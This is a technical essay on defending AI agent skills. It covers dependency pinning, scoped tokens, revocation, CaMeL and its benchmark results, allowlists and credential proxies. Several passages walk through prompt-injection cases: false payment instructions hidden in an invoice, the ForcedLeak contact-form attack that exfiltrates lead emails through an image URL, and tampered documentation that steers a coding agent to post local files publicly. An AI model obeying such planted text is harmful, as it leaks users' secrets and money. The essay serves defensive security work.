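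No one has independently confirmed AIR's count of about 26,000 agents, as the post points out, but some of the story is easier to check. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review through GitHub records. The security company Trail of Bits had demonstrated the same blind spot in skill scanners three weeks earlier.

The signed list would contain the hash of the instruction to visit the website, but not of the page itself. An author can avoid this by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it, but then has to publish a new version whenever the documentation changes. A harness could also record the hash of the outside page, but the check would keep failing for the many pages whose dates or advertisements change with every visit.

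Blocking network access works better for a skill that doesn't need it. The block has to cover the agent's own web tool as well as the skill's scripts, because the agent itself followed the link in AIR's test. The invoice skill's manifest allows no network access, so a harness that applied this limit to everything the agent did for the skill would have blocked the agent from fetching the page.

Remote tool servers have the same weakness. Red Hat (2026) warns that the operator of an MCP server can change what the server returns without changing the plugin that connects to it, so nobody reviews the change. A plugin can pin the server's address but not its responses. If a task needs a live source, the harness has to treat the responses as untrusted and limit what the agent may do with them.

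### Dependencies that change on their own

Script libraries can change in a similar way. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, watched an MCP server on an administrator's workstation for five weeks. The configuration named the same fixed release throughout, yet the server ran with 15 different sets of libraries. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed versions, including one that handles cryptography.

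The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but the launcher ignored it and chose the libraries afresh from a public registry each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Attackers sometimes take over a package and publish a harmful version that stays available for only minutes or hours. If the launcher rebuilds the environment during that time, the server gets the harmful version and exposes the user's credentials to it.

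Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would download libraries from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. Corelight chose these servers for convenience, so the share may not hold for MCP servers in general, and is even less likely to hold for skills. But the unversioned packages in Anthropic's `pdf` skill carry the same risk.

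Lagermann's team froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file with hashes and turning off update checks. Over two weeks, assistants started the servers 457 times in total, and no server's package list changed. The invoice skill could use this method with little trouble because it needs few libraries and no network access.

A lock file covers only the libraries the skill's author listed. Skills can also tell an agent which packages to add to the user's own project, a risk that SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* discusses. To catch those packages, the harness has to control the installer, for example by allowing it to fetch only versions listed in the project's own lock file.

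### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

The invoice skill doesn't use an online service, but a later version might send its totals to the bookkeeper's accounting service. A normal access token for that service might let the script read every ledger, change past entries and add new users. The script would only need to add entries to one ledger for a few minutes.

Macaroons are access tokens that anyone who holds them can restrict further, without asking the service. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. The service starts with its secret key *K*, and each new limit produces another code:

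```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "may only add entries")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only in the March ledger")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires at 17:00")
```

The script's token contains the token number, the three limits and `s3`. The script could add a fourth limit by using `s3` as the next key. It can't remove the expiry time, because it would need `s2`, which it can't compute from `s3`. The service knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with `s3`, and then check that the request respects each limit.

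The harness can therefore keep the broad token outside the sandbox and give the script a narrow one. The script can narrow that token further before passing it to another program. This is the same idea as passing a handle to one spreadsheet, applied to a service on another computer.

Macaroons have a drawback in larger systems because every service that checks one needs *K*, and a service with *K* can also create new tokens. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service that has only the issuer's public key can check tokens but can't issue them. Biscuit also lets developers write the limits as logical rules.

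Both formats work only with services that support them. An ordinary file system doesn't check them, so they can't keep a script away from the payroll files. Anyone who copies a token can normally use it until it expires, and a hijacked script can still add false entries to the March ledger. For an accounting service that accepts only ordinary tokens, the harness could use a broker that submits only one kind of entry and keeps the token out of the script's reach.

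### What remote attestation would add

The accounting service can check the token's limits but not whether the bookkeeper's computer runs the script in a sandbox. Remote attestation addresses this by letting one computer prove to another which software it has started.

A security chip or processor records the hash of each important program as the computer loads it. To check what was loaded, the service sends a random number. The chip signs that number along with the recorded hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The service then compares the hashes with a list of software it trusts.

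With this proof, the service could refuse to issue tokens to a computer running an unknown harness. Attestation might help more when an agent runs in the cloud. The bookkeeper's software could check which sandbox program the provider's machine had started before sending any invoices to that machine.

The chip doesn't automatically record which skill is running or which manifest applies. The harness has to add the hashes of both to the report, and the service has to trust the harness to do so correctly. The report also describes software as it was when it loaded, so it wouldn't reveal a later exploit.

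Attestation would achieve little for the original invoice skill on the bookkeeper's own laptop. The skill doesn't contact a service, so nobody would receive the proof.

### Copies already on users' computers

Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from the computers of people who installed it. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found a case of this on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. Attackers had copied existing skills and published them under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies did nothing harmful until they had been downloaded many times. The attackers then added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them out.

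Zenity says one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This figure may count the same person many times, and Zenity couldn't say how many people the attackers had harmed.

A harness that voided the grant whenever the skill changed would have stopped the new instructions from taking effect silently for people who had approved the harmless version. It wouldn't have protected people who first installed the skill after the change. Signatures would have helped less, since the attackers could have signed the copies with their own keys, and a user would have had to notice that the key wasn't the original author's.

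Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity identified, as did Microsoft. Zenity warns that users who installed them remain at risk until they delete their copies.

A marketplace could close this gap with a signed and dated list of revoked skills, identified by their hashes. The harness would fetch the list regularly and refuse to run any skill on it. Deciding what the harness should do when it can't fetch the list is harder. If it runs the skill anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked skill working. If it refuses, a network failure stops the bookkeeper's work. A reasonable compromise is to let each grant last about a week and renew it whenever a fresh list arrives.

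Revocation often fails elsewhere because programs skip the check. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies websites' identities. eMudhra revoked the certificates the day after the report. But Kudelski Security warns that many programs don't use revocation data and will trust the certificates until their software is updated. The copy of `curl` built into macOS doesn't check either. A skill harness should therefore check for revocation itself instead of leaving it to each skill or launcher.

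Revocation also can't recover what a skill has already sent out. Victims of the copied skills have to replace their stolen keys, and they should check whether the deleted skill had changed the agent's standing instructions.

### The cost of keys and approvals

eMudhra manages keys professionally, yet it issued certificates with keys that outsiders could calculate. A skill author who keeps a private key on a laptop may make simpler mistakes. Users' harnesses will reject the next genuine update if the author loses the key, and will accept a forged one if someone steals it. Authors can reduce the risk from losing a key by naming a backup key in advance, but then they have two keys to protect.

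Approvals also take time. The server in Corelight's lab ran with 15 sets of libraries in five weeks. If each set needed approval, the bookkeeper would get about three requests a week for a single extension.

Authors can release library updates in batches, but waiting leaves known bugs in place. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day, and some of these affected security. A patch like the one for pdfminer.six should reach the invoice skill quickly. But a delay of a few days would avoid many hijacked releases, which tend to disappear within hours. It makes sense to delay routine updates and let urgent patches through after a separate check.

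The harness could also renew a grant automatically if the same key signed the update and the manifest requests no additional access. Someone who stole the key could then send the bookkeeper malicious code without triggering a prompt. This may be an acceptable risk for the invoice skill, because the sandbox would still confine that code to the chosen invoices and one spreadsheet. Automatic renewal would be a bad rule for an email skill, whose existing permissions are enough to do serious harm.

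These demands are hardest on people who publish a small skill in their spare time. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and releases fixes the next morning, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. A marketplace could scan lock files and sign releases for such authors. But its signature would show only that a release came through the author's marketplace account, so anyone who took over the account could publish a signed update.

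A harness could instead accept unsigned skills and pin them by hash. The author of the invoice skill would need no keys, and the sandbox would be just as strict. But the bookkeeper would have to approve every update, because the harness couldn't verify that it came from the same author.

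## CaMeL: limiting what text from a document can cause

Even a perfectly confined parser leaves the agent open to prompt injection, because it can pass malicious instructions to a model with wider access. For example, an attacker could write in an invoice's small print that the supplier has changed banks, and that the reader should pay the balance into a new account and forward last month's bank statement. An agent that can send payments and email may do both.

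Many defences try to detect such sentences. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) objects that catching 99 percent of them isn't enough, because attackers will search for the remaining 1 percent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. Its designers instead assume that a hostile document can fool the model that reads it, and they limit what can happen as a result.

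### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In this design, the harness uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives the documents. The reading model processes the documents but has no tools. If the reading model summarizes an email, the harness stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, and the planning model can use that name to have the harness display the summary without receiving its text.

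The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But someone who can edit the notes can make the reading model return a different address, so the agent sends the document to the attacker even though every step of the plan was right.

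CaMeL therefore stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The designers call these records capabilities, although the records work more like labels than like the file handles a harness could give the invoice script.

### A false payment instruction

The invoice skill only fills in a spreadsheet, so suppose the bookkeeper also gives the agent a payment tool. The bookkeeper types, "Add the invoice in march.pdf to my totals and pay it." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

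1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody has opened the invoice yet.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It calls the sandboxed parser and labels the resulting text as coming from the invoice.
3. The reading model extracts the supplier, date, number, total and bank account into a fixed set of fields.
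4. The interpreter gives each field the same label as the text, because all of them depend on the invoice.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. This is a short Python function that examines the call's arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
text = parse_pdf("invoices/march.pdf")
bill = ask_reading_model("Extract the invoice details", text, Invoice)
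append_row("totals.xlsx", bill.supplier, bill.date,
           bill.number, bill.total)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.total)
```

The instruction to forward the bank statement has no effect, because the program has no line that sends email and the invoice can't add one. The false account number can still reach `send_money`, because the reading model may return it as `bill.account`, which the program then passes to that function. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks this call or requires the bookkeeper's approval.

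The `append_row` call goes through because the skill can't work without it. If the small print also causes the reading model to report the total as 9,400 instead of 940, the wrong figure goes into the spreadsheet. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this remaining risk in general terms. An injection can't add a call to a fixed plan, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses.

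The bookkeeper could avoid the refused payment by keeping suppliers' account numbers in a trusted address book and having the program look them up there. The amount would still come from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that refuses a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Under that policy, the bookkeeper would have to type or approve every amount. A policy that checked only the recipient would save this work, but it could let the agent pay the real supplier ten times the amount owed.

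The record of permitted readers guards against leaks. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to write to the supplier about a late payment, and the program gets the date from the bank statement. An injected sentence could make the reading model copy the account balance into the letter. The letter inherits the statement's permitted readers, who don't include the supplier, so the policy can stop the agent from sending it. The policy would also stop a harmless letter that mentioned only the date, because the interpreter can't determine which parts of the statement the reading model used.

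CaMeL can also improve privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees the request but none of the invoices. Extracting data is easier than planning, so the reading model might be small enough to run on the bookkeeper's own laptop.

The parser still needs its sandbox even with CaMeL, because CaMeL's interpreter tracks values only through its own program and can't detect what hostile code inside a PDF library does.

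The design also needs tools with a clear meaning. A policy can check the recipient and amount of a `send_money` call. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a mouse click has no such meaning, since the same click might log in or delete data depending on what is on the screen. Shell commands pose a similar problem, which is another reason for a harness that uses CaMeL to replace the terminal with narrow operations.

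### AgentDojo results

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat systems. It also includes 35 attacker goals, which it plants as instructions in the material the agent reads.

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". In later tests, CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks, but its task performance was much worse.

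In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies off and then on, three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the table includes only those that did.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
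| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models was enough to stop almost every attack. About two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so they fail even without a policy. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

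Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but in larger tests CaMeL also left many tasks unfinished. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, failed at 22 and blocked 26. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, so CaMeL might do better if its own designers set it up.

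CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's policies turned off. Compared with no defence, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL.

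The same study split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and planted 949 attacks for each model. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.5 percent for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, so few of these attacks are left for CaMeL to prevent with the newest models.

But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and a real attacker can keep rewriting one until it works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this automatically. PIGuard, a filter for detecting injections, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeeded. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions still protected it. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore a poor reason to give a model an unrestricted payment tool.

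CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. The invoice skill could avoid much of this extra token use because its steps never change. The harness could save one approved program and run it on every new batch, using a model only for the extraction.

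### Follow-up work

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another. In their example, which uses three agents that each run CaMeL, an orchestrator gets job applicants' details from a database through a second agent, then asks a third to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator treats the summary as untrusted data but includes it in its message to the third agent, which treats the whole message as a request from its user. An instruction hidden in the database can therefore reach the third agent's planning model, and in the example that agent also emails the data to an outside address.

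The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts: a trusted instruction that the receiving planning model can read, and a set of values that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the AgentDojo test with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. A harness that gives the invoice skill its own agent session would need the same separation.

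Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks values. Suppose a program sets a variable to "low" and changes it to "high" only if the bank balance is above 10,000. Otherwise, the second assignment never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as depending on the balance, even though "low" reveals that the balance is at most 10,000. CaMeL can also retry after a policy blocks a call, and repeated refusals can reveal a secret a little at a time.

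To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language and used a computer to check the proofs of its security properties. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Randori completed more tasks partly because its programs can explicitly mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. This step is called endorsement, and the proofs can't show whether a given endorsement is wise.

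CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible steps and searches for a path that would break a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can write a better program. Before the agent opened any file, CaMeLoT could reject the invoice program because it pays an account taken from the invoice. CaMeLoT covered 22 of 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The others depend on facts that the harness can get only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

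### Documents that have to give instructions

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill according to a text file, and both successful attacks on Randori targeted it by replacing the file with a false payment request. The CaMeL paper reports a similar success in its own evaluation and places it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. A harness can't distinguish the real bill from the false one by their labels alone, because both are untrusted files that the user asked the agent to follow.

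In another task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the runs by Garby and colleagues, the planning model never saw the hostile text, but it wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The policies were off, and the attacks succeeded.

Vague requests have the same effect. Ma and colleagues group tasks by whether the user specifies both the action and its details, only the action, or neither, with the rest coming from a document. Attacks succeeded much more often when both came from the document. "Pay this invoice" leaves only the details to the supplier, while "deal with whatever is in my inbox" lets anyone who writes to the bookkeeper suggest the action.

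Other tasks only need a plan that can change. An ordinary agent can stop if it finds that `march.pdf` is a credit note, but a CaMeL program can respond only if the planning model already wrote a branch for credit notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to fixing the plan this early. *ActGuard* (2026) makes a similar objection to several defences that restrict tools before the agent knows what it will find.

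FIDES, a related system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data and checks each tool call, as CaMeL does. It is more flexible, planning one action at a time while hiding untrusted results from the planning model.

More branches can help CaMeL too, and Foerster and colleagues used them to let an agent operate ordinary desktop programs. The agent's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. It kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest models without the defence. False data can also determine which branch runs. In one attack, a fake cookie notice triggered a step that the plan included for real notices, and the agent clicked through to a malicious website. If the invoice program pays overdue bills at once and holds the rest until Friday, a supplier can get paid early by printing "overdue"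 on the page.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving requests. The invoice skill needs only a few rules, which its manifest could include. A general office assistant would need rules for every tool and for sharing every kind of document. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies.

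### Why a malicious skill is a different problem

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and text from documents as untrusted. A skill's instructions don't fit either category. The planning model has to read SKILL.md to get the procedure, so the harness loads the file as trusted text. Pan and colleagues point out that the file can then shape the model's reasoning before any tool call. If a malicious author writes that every batch of invoices must end with an email to an "archive" address, the planning model may put that email in the program even if none of the documents contains an injection.

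The policies still apply to the added line. If the email contains the bank statement, the statement's list of permitted readers can stop the email. Garby and colleagues prove a similar result for their own language. Even if an attacker fully controls the planning model, the model's program can't get past the checks in the tools unless it uses endorsement.

But those checks depend on correct labels. CaMeLoT trusts any value written directly in the program, which makes sense when the planning model has read only the user's request. If SKILL.md contains an attacker's account number, the planning model can copy it into the program, where CaMeLoT would trust it as if the bookkeeper had typed it. The payment policy would then accept the recipient. To prevent this, the harness could allow a payment only if the account number appears in the bookkeeper's own message or address book.

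For the invoice skill, the harness could also keep SKILL.md away from the planning model. The skill always performs the same operation, so the harness could offer it as one tool and label everything it returns as untrusted. The planning model would still need a description of the tool. Agents currently take that description from the skill's header, so the bookkeeper or an IT department would have to write a new one or check the author's. This approach wouldn't work for Anthropic's `docx` skill, which has no single fixed operation.

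## ForcedLeak: when a permitted address leaks data

CaMeL can block a message based on the data in it, but most agent products rely on a simpler last defence, an allowlist of the addresses that the agent or its user's browser may contact. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw that let attackers get past such a list in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and gave it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

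### From a contact form to an outside server

Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted Noma's own report on a web forum. The attack starts with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns a form on a company's website into a record of a possible customer, or lead. In outline, it works like this:

1. An attacker submits the form with instructions for the agent in a free-text field, and Salesforce stores them with the lead.
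2. An employee later asks the agent to look at that lead and answer its questions.
3. The agent follows the attacker's instructions along with the employee's. It looks up the email addresses of other leads and adds an image to its answer, with those email addresses inside the image's web address.
4. The browser checks the image's domain against Salesforce's Content Security Policy, finds it on the allowlist and requests the image. The request delivers the data to whoever runs the server.

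The domain's registration had expired, but Salesforce had left the domain on the list. Noma bought it for $5. Noma's report describes a demonstration, not a real theft.

The browser enforced the policy correctly, and a sandbox around a script would not have stopped the leak, because the request came from the page that displayed the agent's answer. Tighter access to the records would have helped. An agent answering one lead's questions doesn't need the other leads' email addresses, and if it couldn't look them up, the image request could have leaked little of value.

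In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls the attack a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. According to Help Net Security, Noma's later white paper found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also handle both untrusted input and sensitive data.

### Salesforce's response

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a second allowlist, Trusted URLs, for its agents' output. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce calling this "a crucial defense-in-depth control", meaning it should limit the damage after an injection has succeeded. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, enforcement started on 8 September, and administrators had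 to list every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption.

In August, Salesforce had also made its agents ask for confirmation before ten kinds of action, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* present this as a general precaution against prompt injection and warn that service agents will ask more often. The confirmation requirement wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, because displaying an image isn't one of the ten actions.

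### What a list of destinations leaves unchecked

A domain allowlist checks only the destination's domain name. In ForcedLeak, an allowed domain had changed owners. The list also doesn't control what a request contains or whose account receives it, so data can leak even when every domain still belongs to the company the administrator meant to allow.

Widely used hosts that accept uploads are therefore weak entries on an allowlist. The policy that let ForcedLeak through also allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com and cloudinary.com, two services that host files for paying customers. An attacker might have been able to rent space there instead of buying the expired domain, although Noma doesn't report testing this.

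In a case that Noma's white paper calls ContextCrush, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor for help, and the agent fetched documentation that an attacker had tampered with. Hidden instructions in the documentation told the agent to read local files and copy them into an attacker-controlled GitHub issue, which is a public discussion page. Any allowlist that included github.com would have permitted the connection.

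Such entries are hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a preset list of about 70 domains for the cloud version of Codex, partly because finding the right ones "might take some trial and error". The preset includes github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com. The worked example in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* adds docs.google.com, where anyone can open an account. The security company PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites with user-generated content, and to block images unless the agent must show them.

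Codex can also limit an agent to HTTP methods that read data, such as GET, and block those that normally submit it. That stops ordinary uploads, but ForcedLeak leaked data through an image request, which uses GET. Looking up a domain name can also leak data, because the lookup goes to a server that the domain's owner may control. NVIDIA therefore recommends also restricting sandboxes to trusted name servers.

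### Google's managed sandbox

A stricter default is to block every domain until a developer lists it. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a Linux sandbox that works this way. If the developer attaches files from Google's storage service or skills from its registry, the sandbox gets a token that works only for those folders or skills, and it holds no other credentials for the project. The login details for an MCP server go only to that server.

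This would suit the invoice skill fairly well, but the agent still has some broad access inside the sandbox. It has a bash terminal, and all the attached skills share one file system. The sandbox remains for seven days after its last use, so one week's invoices may still be there when the next week's arrive. A developer could avoid that by starting a new sandbox for each batch.

Keeping the network off by default also makes PDFs harder to parse. Google preinstalls pandas and a few other Python packages, but no PDF library, and the agent can install packages only when the network is on. As with the Claude API's container, the skill's author could put a copy of pypdf in the skill's folder.

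Google sells a similar sandbox through its Gemini API with the opposite default. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, it allows all outbound traffic unless the developer sets an allowlist. Several of the sample allowlists end with `*`, which permits every domain. A sample configuration for the closed version, in a copy of Google's instructions published by Kortix, also ends with `*`, so a developer who pastes it in loses the protection of the closed default, perhaps without noticing.

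### Fetching an invoice from a link

Suppose some suppliers email a link instead of attaching a PDF. The simplest change is to give the invoice skill network access, but a hijacked parser could then send out every invoice it can read. It would be safer for the harness to run a separate downloader that takes one address and returns one file. The downloader has no access to the bookkeeper's files, cookies or passwords, and the parser still has no network access.

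If the model is allowed to compose the address, a malicious invoice can make the model hide data in it, as in ForcedLeak. The harness should therefore accept only an address that appears, character for character, in the bookkeeper's request or the supplier's email. The supplier already knows the address in its email, so requesting it reveals little more than that someone opened the link. If the email contains many links and the model chooses between them, its choice can still leak a little information. The harness can avoid this by having the bookkeeper click the link.

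The downloader could also become a confused deputy. A link might point to another machine on the office network, which an outsider can't reach but the downloader can. The downloader should refuse private network addresses, repeat the check after every redirect, and stop at a fixed file size.

This design can't fetch invoices that require a login. The bookkeeper would have to download those in a browser, or the harness would need a broker for each supplier's site.

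OpenAI applies a stricter rule to its own staff's use of Codex. It allows web fetches only from a cache it maintains, so the agent doesn't contact the live site. This works well for reading public documentation, but a supplier's private invoice wouldn't be in the cache.

### Sending scans to a text-recognition service

Some invoices arrive as scans. Tesseract can read them on the bookkeeper's laptop, but suppose its results are poor and the bookkeeper pays for an online service. The narrowest design is a broker that offers the sandboxed script a single operation:

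```
recognize(page: PNG image, at most 5 MB) -> text
```

The broker checks that the input is an image of the permitted size, adds the bookkeeper's key, sends the image to one fixed address and returns the text. The script never has the key and can't choose the address, the account or anything else about the request.

A hijacked script could still draw the text of other invoices into an image and submit it. But the image would go to the bookkeeper's own account at a company that already receives the bookkeeper's scans, so the attacker would gain nothing unless they could read that account. The script could also run up a large bill, but a limit on pages per batch would contain it. The text the company returns is as untrusted as the scan.

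Somebody has to write a broker like this for each service and update it when the service changes. The script also can't use a service's features, such as recognizing handwriting or returning the position of each word, until the broker offers them.

### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

A broker with one operation may be too narrow for skills that use many parts of a service. A proxy can instead let the program write its own requests and swap a placeholder for the real key, as Claude Code's local sandbox can. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes Google's Gemini version of this method, where a dummy token satisfies the login check in GitHub's command-line program.

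In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic calls such a key a network secret. The user lists the hosts that should receive it, and Anthropic's proxy adds it to a request after the request has left the virtual machine. The proxy never adds it to requests to public package registries or Anthropic's API.

A hijacked script can still misuse the key at the listed hosts, so Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* advises developers to provide only credentials "whose full scope of access you are willing to grant". Adding a secret in Claude Code also lets sessions reach the secret's hosts, even if the allowlist would otherwise block them. Several of Google's Gemini samples pair a hidden GitHub token with an allowlist entry for every domain. Those settings protect the token, but a hijacked script could still send files from the sandbox to any domain.

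### Fixing the account that receives the data

The Cowork flaw showed that hiding the user's key isn't enough if an attacker can supply their own. The proxy also has to check which account or project each request is for.

Anthropic does this for GitHub with a proxy that allows API requests only for the repositories the user attached to the session. An agent that followed instructions like those in ContextCrush therefore couldn't post to an attacker's repository through the proxy. However, if an attached repository is public, anything the agent posts there is public too.

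The lost functions are unusually well documented:

- Requests through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, fail whatever credentials the user supplies.
- The `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands rely on GraphQL, so they fail too. Claude has to make the equivalent requests through GitHub's other interface.
- Projects v2, GitHub's planning boards, works only through GraphQL, so Claude can't use it through the proxy.
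- Claude can't download a source archive from an unattached repository, even a public one.
- The proxy rejects attempts to delete a branch or publish a tag.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it blocks GraphQL. A likely reason is that GraphQL requests all go to one address and have the repository name in the body, so they are harder to check than requests that have it in the address.

A broker for the bookkeeper's accounting service could likewise set the account and ledger itself, so the script supplies only each invoice's details.

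### Installing packages before the documents arrive

Package registries also accept uploads, because authors publish packages through them. A parser that needs a registry only for installation shouldn't be able to contact it while processing invoices.

In Codex's cloud version, a setup script installs packages with full internet access, and the network is off by default when the agent starts work. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex Cloud Environments* that caching the setup can cut the starting delay from minutes to seconds for teams that run tasks often. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, users have to reset the cache if a project change makes it incompatible, and in business accounts a reset affects everyone who shares the environment.

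Full access during setup is still more than the invoice skill needs. A malicious package can run code while it installs, so the sandbox should contain no invoices or keys at that point. A company can restrict access further with a package mirror, its own server with copies of approved versions. The setup script contacts only the mirror, which accepts no uploads from sandboxes. The mirror also shouldn't forward requests for unknown packages to the public registry, because a malicious script could leak data by putting it in the name of a package that doesn't exist.

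If Claude needs another library halfway through a task, it has to work without that library, or someone has to add it to the mirror and restart the task. This would rarely happen with the invoice skill, but it could happen often with a skill that writes new code for each document.

### Approving a transfer

Some transfers, such as sending a contract to a new lawyer, don't fit any fixed rule. The harness can ask the user to approve each one, but it should show the recipient and the exact content, and the approval should cover only that transfer. An approval prompt that named only the domain would not have helped with ForcedLeak, because the domain looked as though it belonged to Salesforce.

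Approval prompts work best for transfers that happen a few times a month, because people tire of them. They also stop unattended work until somebody answers. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent avoids the wait by using a firewall to block requests outside an allowlist and adding a warning to the pull request, the page where a developer reviews its changes. The developer can then allow the domain before the next run.

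### Replacing the shell with named operations

A skill that needs a command rarely needs every command. To turn scanned pages into images, for example, the invoice skill has to run pdftoppm, and the harness could offer that as a named operation:

```
render(invoice: 1 to 200,
       page: 1 to 50,
       quality: "normal" or "high") -> PNG image
```

The harness checks that each argument is in range and starts pdftoppm directly with a fixed set of options. Because no shell interprets the request, punctuation can't add a second command. The script identifies the invoice by its number in the batch, so it can't name a different file, and a supplier can't choose a file name that pdftoppm would read as an option.

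The harness still has to run pdftoppm in a sandbox with no network access and only the one file, because the PDF can be unsafe even when the arguments are valid.

Each program needs its own operation, which somebody has to revise if the program's options change. Users also can no longer combine programs in ways nobody planned for, which made a simple question about recent files take so much work to answer in Co-do.

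### Using a disposable machine

Named operations don't suit Anthropic's `docx` skill, because Claude writes new code for each document. The alternative is to allow any command in a virtual machine that has no keys or network and contains only copies of the chosen documents. Afterwards, the harness takes out the finished file and deletes the virtual machine.

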